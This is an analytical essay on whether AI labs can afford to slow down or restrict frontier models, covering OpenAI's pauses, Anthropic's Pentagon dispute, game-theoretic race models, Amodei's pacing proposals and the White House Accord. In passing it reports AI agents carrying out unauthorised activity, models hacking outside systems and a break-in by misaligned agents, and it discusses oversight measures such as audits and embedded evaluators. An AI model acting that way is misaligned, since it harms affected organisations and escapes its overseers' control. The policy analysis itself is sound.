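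The evidence for that is poor. Forlini and other journalists who reported the slowdown attribute it to the reception of GPT-6.2 and to stronger competition, and Forlini does not mention the pauses. The most common complaints were about how the model behaved in use. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on launch day that the model was very intelligent but that OpenAI still had a lot to do to make it easier to work with. GPT-6.2 also came out only 11 weeks after the first Astra. OpenAI might have sold more if it had waited longer and fixed those faults, so rushing the release could have done at least as much damage as any delay.

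GPT-6, which OpenAI publicly delayed for safety, sold far better than its successor, GPT-6.2. Huxiu puts GPT-6's share of developer spending at 23.9%, against 5.9% for GPT-6.2 at the same stage after launch. The wait of a few weeks doesn't seem to have put customers off a model they liked.

OpenAI has had trouble raising money too. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion. Investors were hesitating before GPT-6.2 came out, so that model cannot be the whole explanation. The pauses might have worried some of them, but OpenAI's finances were enough to explain their hesitation. It had reported much less revenue in October than it had led investors to expect, and it was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it took in.

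OpenAI even earns money from one of its restrictions. It limits Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to approved users through a programme called Daybreak, and Forlini describes Daybreak's security products as a major focus for the company. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, quotes an OpenAI spokesman who mentioned cybersecurity as a source of "significant new commercial opportunities". A restricted release can therefore become a specialised product, at least when respectable customers want the restricted ability.

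### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over how a model already on sale could be used. The government wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In February 2026, President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products throughout the federal government, according to Nolan. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

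In the same month, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which could have stopped its whole business, though it was prepared to accept a penalty for two specific restrictions. This makes commercial sense, because a lab that bans two uses loses the customers who want those uses, whereas a long pause could lose it customers of every kind.

The direct loss was the work that federal agencies would have given Anthropic. The indirect loss could be larger, because the designation may also deter private customers, especially those that work for the military. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might put off buying its products, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The warning was about possible losses and did not include a count of customers who had already left.

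Anthropic kept growing after it lost the government business. Its revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the president's order. A federal contract worth $1 billion a year would have been about 1.5% of its revenue at the annual rate it reached in the third quarter. The same loss could have put a smaller lab, or one that had built its business around defence, out of business.

Parts of the government still dealt with Anthropic, too. By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos. The Treasury was reportedly seeking access, and White House officials met the company to discuss the model. The government badly wanted Mythos, which must have softened the effect of the ban. A lab with an ordinary product could not have expected such exceptions.

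Competition affected the dispute mainly by giving the Pentagon other suppliers. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military uses by 2026. If every frontier lab had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or use weaker models. Because rivals were available, Anthropic's refusal probably had less effect on whether the uses it objected to went ahead than on which company supplied the models for them.

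But only part of Anthropic's loss came from competition. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys elsewhere. The government went further by ordering every agency to stop using Anthropic's products and attaching a damaging label to the company. If it had only given the military work to a rival, Anthropic would have lost little beyond that contract. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can isolate a lab for its restrictions, but a lab would lose less by turning down an ordinary customer.

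Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. The rulings do not directly contradict each other because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

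The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every lab that trains and updates a model has some of this ability, and many safeguards depend on it. If the reasoning stands, other labs may find it more expensive to insist on limits in military contracts. A court is unlikely to make the Pentagon buy Claude, so even if Anthropic wins, it might repair its reputation without recovering the lost work.

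### Safety as a selling point

A reputation for caution could also help a lab win customers, because companies that connect an AI agent to their files and customer records have good reason to worry about what it might do there. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, BNN Bloomberg reports. A bank that had received such a notice might well pay more for a system it trusted.

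Anthropic's sales fit this idea. It has long presented itself as the more cautious company, and its third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, most of it from businesses. After the summer's incidents, Nolan wrote that the two labs appeared to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. This competition suggests that both labs think people care about safety.

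However, people mostly explain Anthropic's success by its products. Reuters credits an update to Claude Code with much of the company's recovery from late 2025. Forlini quotes an early tester of GPT-6.2 who recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for programming because he disliked how the OpenAI model worked.

The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that its products mattered more than its reputation for caution. The company was about as well known for caution in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, yet its growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to customers preferring rivals' models. Similarly, OpenAI's August pause won public praise from Helen Toner, a former board member, but the company's revenue stalled a few months later when customers did not like its new model. Any customers that caution attracts are apparently too few to make up for a weaker product.

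Customers may also value some kinds of safety more than others. A business gains directly from an agent that stays within its instructions and does not leak data. It gains almost nothing for itself from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon, and it loses something when a lab delays a better model. Labs can therefore expect the market to reward reliability but not a pause. A lab may still hope that a visible pause will persuade customers that it is careful in general, but the sales figures do not show whether this happens.

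The Pentagon dispute might have been a better test, since it drew attention to Anthropic's principles without changing its models. A jump in sales the next day could plausibly have been due to those principles. But quarterly revenue is too coarse to show such a jump, and Anthropic also announced Mythos in April and Claude Opus 4.8 in May, which could also have affected revenue. Records of why individual customers switched would be much more informative, as would evidence that they paid more for a model of the same quality from a more cautious lab.

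The case is somewhat stronger for staff. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Some people in the industry thought the letter led directly to the labs' pauses. Labs depend on a small number of researchers who are hard to replace, so a company that ignores their fears could lose far more than a few weeks of training.

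Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without the pause. OpenAI had recently lost its heads of ethics and safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment work. Axios does not report why they left, and nobody can count the people who stayed because of the pause. Anthropic also paused training, but Jacob Coxon still left in September because he thought the company was racing. Staff who join a lab for its principles may be quicker to leave when they think it has abandoned those principles.

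Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that labs needed to slow down predictably and in ways outsiders could verify. Employees and customers who agree with him would give a lab only limited credit for a pause it announces after the fact and can end whenever it likes.

### Growth after restraint

Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, restricted Mythos and defied the Pentagon, and by late 2026 it was the largest AI lab by revenue. In early December its shares traded about 45% above their offer price, although its filing had warned investors about the Pentagon dispute and possible delays. This success doesn't rule out that holding back cost it money.

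Anthropic's revenue more than doubled while it was restricting Mythos, but nobody can observe what it would have earned if it had released the model earlier. The growth alone therefore doesn't show whether the restriction cost Anthropic a lot of money, cost it nothing, or even made it money.

Labs may also hold back models because they are already successful. Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public because its other models were selling so well and no competitor had an equivalent. A lab with falling sales and an impatient lender would have found the same decision much harder, and might have released the model. If mainly strong labs hold back, labs that hold back will tend to do well afterwards, whether or not caution helps them.

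The two safety delays were also short. Anthropic restricted Mythos for nine weeks, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it would slow down. Most customers will not rebuild their systems around another company's model in that time. They might switch if a lab stayed a full generation behind for a year, and by then its rivals would have extra income to spend on pulling further ahead.

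## What could make holding back affordable?

The safety delays of 2026 lasted weeks. A lab could more easily afford a longer delay if its rivals slowed down at the same time, because its customers would have no better model to move to. Rivals might slow down by choice or because a government required it.

### When rivals slow down by choice

In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two profit-seeking firms would keep AI development to a safe pace without government help. Each firm in their model chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace and keeps it, so the labs can't respond to each other.

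Safety also improves over time. Fudenberg and Koh model it as a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm's AI advances. There is no danger while both firms' AI stays at or below the threshold. Once either firm's AI exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit grows as its own AI improves and shrinks as its rival's AI improves. Racing adds α to the growth rate of a firm's own profit and subtracts a smaller amount, β, from the growth rate of its rival's profit. In the simplest case, the hazard λ (the rate at which disasters occur) stays the same no matter how far the leading firm is above the threshold.

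Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace themselves, moving only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β), but they face no danger. They earn more by pacing themselves if the hazard outweighs the lost growth:

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

If the hazard is lower than this, pacing can't last, because either firm would gain by racing.

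Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race no matter what. The leader could slow to the speed of safety until the rival catches up. It would avoid the danger for that time but give up growth of (1 − g)α, so slowing down pays if

λ > (1 − g)α

Above this higher limit, racing can't last, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

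| Hazard | What can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Both firms earn more by racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Each firm's best speed depends on what its rival does |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle range, with a hazard equivalent to 0.9. A leader that slows down alone earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. But if the firms start level and both slow down, each earns about 16% more than if both race, so each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same.

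A threat can provide some of this trust. Each firm keeps to a safe pace, but if either speeds up, the other races from then on. In the middle range, this threat is enough to keep both firms at the safe pace. It fails when the hazard is low, because the firms would rather race anyway. A government might still want them to slow down, since Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits and not the harm to everyone else.

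Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard of 0.6 moves from the middle range into the range where only pacing lasts. Restraint also depends on where the firms start. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, a leader gives up its lead by slowing down and letting its rival catch up. If safety is too far behind, the wait is so long and dangerous that the leader prefers to keep racing.

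These results assume only two firms, both of which know the hazard and can see where the threshold is. Anthropic had trouble telling whether its models had crossed its own thresholds, so rival labs would struggle to agree on a shared one. In the middle range, the model also can't predict whether the firms will race or pace.

Amodei describes another way for restraint to spread without a rule. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. The approach probably works best for practices that cost little to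 copy, unlike a long slowdown.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Labs develop and use models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag, L, between when a firm improves its AI and when its rival finds out. During the lag, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but by then it is too late to undo the lead.

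If the hazard is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Applying Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example above, with a constant hazard and their discount rate, gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Extra profit by the end of a secret race of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |

The lags are in the model's own time units, which can't be converted into months. But the more the firms fear a disaster, the more secrecy there can be without ending their restraint. Above the upper limit, pacing can last however long the lag is.

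A firm can benefit from letting outsiders report on its unreleased models, because a rival has less reason to race if it can see that the firm isn't racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found almost the opposite in a 2013 model, in which teams often take more risks if they know one another's capability. But the teams in that model choose how careful to be only once, so they can't use the information to punish a rival for speeding up.

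Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators such as METR. For this to work, rivals would have to hear what the evaluators learn about a lab's progress. METR has already seen private data at Anthropic that it could not publish.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Amodei argued for slowing down in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet.

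He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are good subjects for studying those dangers, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but Amodei wrote that the limits would require the whole industry to take part, and that some forms of them would also need government support.

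The second essay, published on 30 November, quantified this division. According to *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's own measures are experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Matter | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives them employee-like access | The same at every frontier lab |
| Using a new model to improve later ones | Waits 14 days | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
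| Training | Delays the main training of its next model from November until at least January | No training of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities |
| Release | Pauses general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve | Testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release |

Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security research during the 14 days. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

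Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost worthless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer control its AI, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, the waits add up to only 84 days. On the same assumptions, the waits Amodei wants in law would add up to 360 to 540 days, about as long as the extra year or two he hopes for. The difference between the two totals is a fair measure of how much longer Amodei thinks a lab can hold back when its rivals have to do the same.

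Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise public awareness. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The six-week training delay may hurt Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei notes that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay appeared. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not panic at the news of a delay.

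### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has supported both pacing and public rules in general terms. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. In June, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had said that safety frameworks should "continue to be developed through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026). Neither Altman's response nor Lehane's statement commits OpenAI to a particular speed.

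Parekh writes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new way to measure capability based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Labs could use a shared measure to agree on how fast their models are improving.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Staying private spares OpenAI some pressure from the stock market. But at the same time it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return.

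On the day of Altman's remark, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would have good reason to want more than OpenAI's assurances.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer of frontier models should have:

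- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

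Most of the main American frontier labs signed, so the accord covers many of the labs that are most worried about each other. But it has no penalties for violations and doesn't limit how fast labs can move. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain just as much from arriving early as it did before.

The audits could still make the race safer by prompting labs to put more effort into safety. Gan tests this by making all three labs in his model devote a larger share of their compute to safety research.

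| Compute spent on safety | Compute racing labs spend on capability research | Risk of catastrophe when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Extra safety research lowers the risk, but the labs offset part of that reduction by going faster. In the last row, they spend everything on capabilities and safety and nothing on customers. Real labs need sales revenue, which Gan leaves out, so they would probably speed up less.

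Gan's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from how he built his model, in which only a change in the rewards for speed or in who bears the danger can slow the labs down. He doesn't estimate how well the audits would work. An auditor that caught a dangerous AI model in time could prevent a disaster without slowing the labs down.

Audits could also slow the race, as Fudenberg and Koh describe, by showing each lab that its rivals are not racing in secret. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, and the auditors report to each company's own board. Labs might learn some of this information at the regular meetings.

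### A law for every frontier lab

A law could bind American labs that would never hold back a model voluntarily. But existing laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly require labs to publish safety frameworks and let each lab decide how fast to develop and release models.

Amodei's proposals have become more demanding. In June 2026, he asked for mandatory testing of frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, portrayed lawmakers as very slow to act. By November, he also wanted a limit on the speed of AI development.

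That limit, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. If every American lab had to wait, none would fall behind the others by complying.

The waiting period would slow the labs by less than its full length, because they could keep using their previous models for research. It would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, unless the law counted the steps together.

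Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a lab was secretly using a new model in its own research. Amodei's other principles partly deal with this. Evaluators inside the lab could watch how it used the model, and labs would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally.

He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they obey the new rules. And he wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives.

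The largest obstacle is political. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and Parekh writes that Washington dismissed Amodei's first essay as a hoax. The accord leaves room for its measures to become law one day, but Gan points out that each lab would still be free to choose its speed.

### Would antitrust law allow an agreement?

If Congress won't set a limit, the labs could try to agree on one themselves. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies that jointly delay better products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

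American law already treats some kinds of cooperation more leniently. Gan cites Justice Department guidance on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers certain joint research ventures and standard-setting. The authorities judge these under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal.

Gan thinks regulators could distinguish agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A shared test for dangerous abilities is easy to classify as permitted, but a shared limit on the pace of research is harder because it determines when customers get a better product. Customers might gain for a while if labs moved compute from research to serving them, but Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether they would be better off overall. He doesn't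 claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Even the accord may raise antitrust concerns. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which warned about the companies' regular meetings to set standards.

An antitrust exemption would allow labs to cooperate but not require them to. Any lab could still refuse to join, or join and cheat, and a secret head start would be just as valuable if every other lab kept to the agreement. Congress could make the agreement enforceable or set the limit itself. If the law set the limit, labs would not need to agree on anything with their competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

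Pacing without an agreement, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, may also carry less legal risk. But it works best when labs know how advanced their rivals' unreleased models are, and exchanging that information could attract regulators' attention.

### Removing the reward for being first

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately and in full, labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule, without any limits on their research. All the labs would have the same knowledge and reach each stage together, so none could win the prize for market leadership by getting there first.

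Publication also makes each lab take the whole danger into account. Suppose one of three labs does more research and keeps the results private. It keeps all the time it gains but causes only a third of the total hazard. If it publishes everything, its extra work brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three labs had sped up together, and adds a third as much hazard. The danger for each month gained is the same as if all three had sped up, so the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set.

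Real publication would fall short of this. Gan names three problems:

- A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does.
- A lab can keep some research private, which gives it a reason to race again.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and Gan's model leaves them out.

Labs don't have to publish, and each would gain by keeping its best ideas while reading everyone else's. Gan also assumes that publication leaves the value of each lab's ordinary business unchanged, but a company that had spent billions on research might lose customers to newcomers that got the results for free. Publishing some findings could also help people build dangerous models without safeguards.

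Anthropic is reluctant to publish capability research because it fears speeding up AI. That is compatible with Gan's result, which holds only if every lab publishes everything at once. If only one lab publishes, it helps its rivals while they keep their own secrets.

Fudenberg and Koh's result requires much less openness. Labs would have to reveal how capable their unreleased models are, but not how they built them. Disclosing only capabilities would be easier to arrange and much less useful to anyone who wanted to copy the models.

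| Proposal | Does it bind rivals? | Does it limit speed? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own measures | No | Slightly | Partly, through evaluators inside the company |
| White House Accord | Only morally | No | Partly: auditors check, but need not publish |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes, in the United States | Yes | Yes, if evaluators get full access |
| Antitrust exemption | No, only those that agree | Only if the agreement does | Only if the agreement provides for it |
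| Full, immediate publication | Only if a law requires it | Indirectly, by removing the reward for being first | Poorly, because labs can hide findings |

### Would such rules protect the biggest labs?

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Large labs can easily pay for auditors, evaluators and lawyers that a newcomer might not be able to afford. Companies that help write the rules can also shape them in their own favor.

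Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. If every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf also questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

In August 2026, the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, but kept the rules private. Smaller labs have already complained about being left out and are unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

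Part of Amodei's reply is the design of his law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up with a weaker model would face no new costs until it had nearly caught up. The waiting period could even help the start-up, because it would apply only to models with greater capabilities than before and so would slow the leader most. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the leader waits while its rival catches up.

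This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company approaching the frontier would face the full cost just as it was becoming a serious competitor. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having the government pay for evaluators and by giving smaller developers a say in the rules. Letting the biggest labs draft the rules would make the problem worse.

Competition and safety also conflict here. Gan finds that each additional lab makes the race more dangerous, so a rule that kept newcomers out could reduce the risk while raising prices and concentrating power. People who worry more about powerful companies than about catastrophe could reasonably reject that tradeoff.

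### Would foreign or open-weight developers fill the gap?

An American law would not bind Chinese labs. According to Parekh, Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the proposed waits added up to 360 to 540 days over six generations of models, they could erase that lead. The actual delay would be shorter, since labs could keep working with older models during each wait, but China could still catch up.

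Amodei wants to protect the United States' lead with tighter export controls, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to get advanced chips. By Mowshowitz's summary, he also thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees and supports three bills on chips and export controls that Amodei has endorsed.

In Gan's model, even a common rule limited to 12 months of delay removes more than a third of the risk. A government could decide how long the slowdown lasts based on how much of the lead it was willing to give up.

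China might also slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results could apply to competition between the United States and China, because the risk of a disaster that hurt both would give each a reason to hold back. The two governments would need some way to check on each other, which is much harder between states than between American companies. The White House has taken a first step by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it.

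Open-weight models are a more immediate problem, because the best of them are only months behind the frontier and developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A US law could stop American companies, but not foreign ones, from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

Export controls would slow foreign open-weight developers too. Some of them probably depend on learning from American models, so they would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. But foreign developers would keep improving while the leading labs waited, so a long American slowdown would narrow the gap. Gan's proposal for full publication is the most vulnerable to this problem, because it would give foreign developers the findings they lacked.
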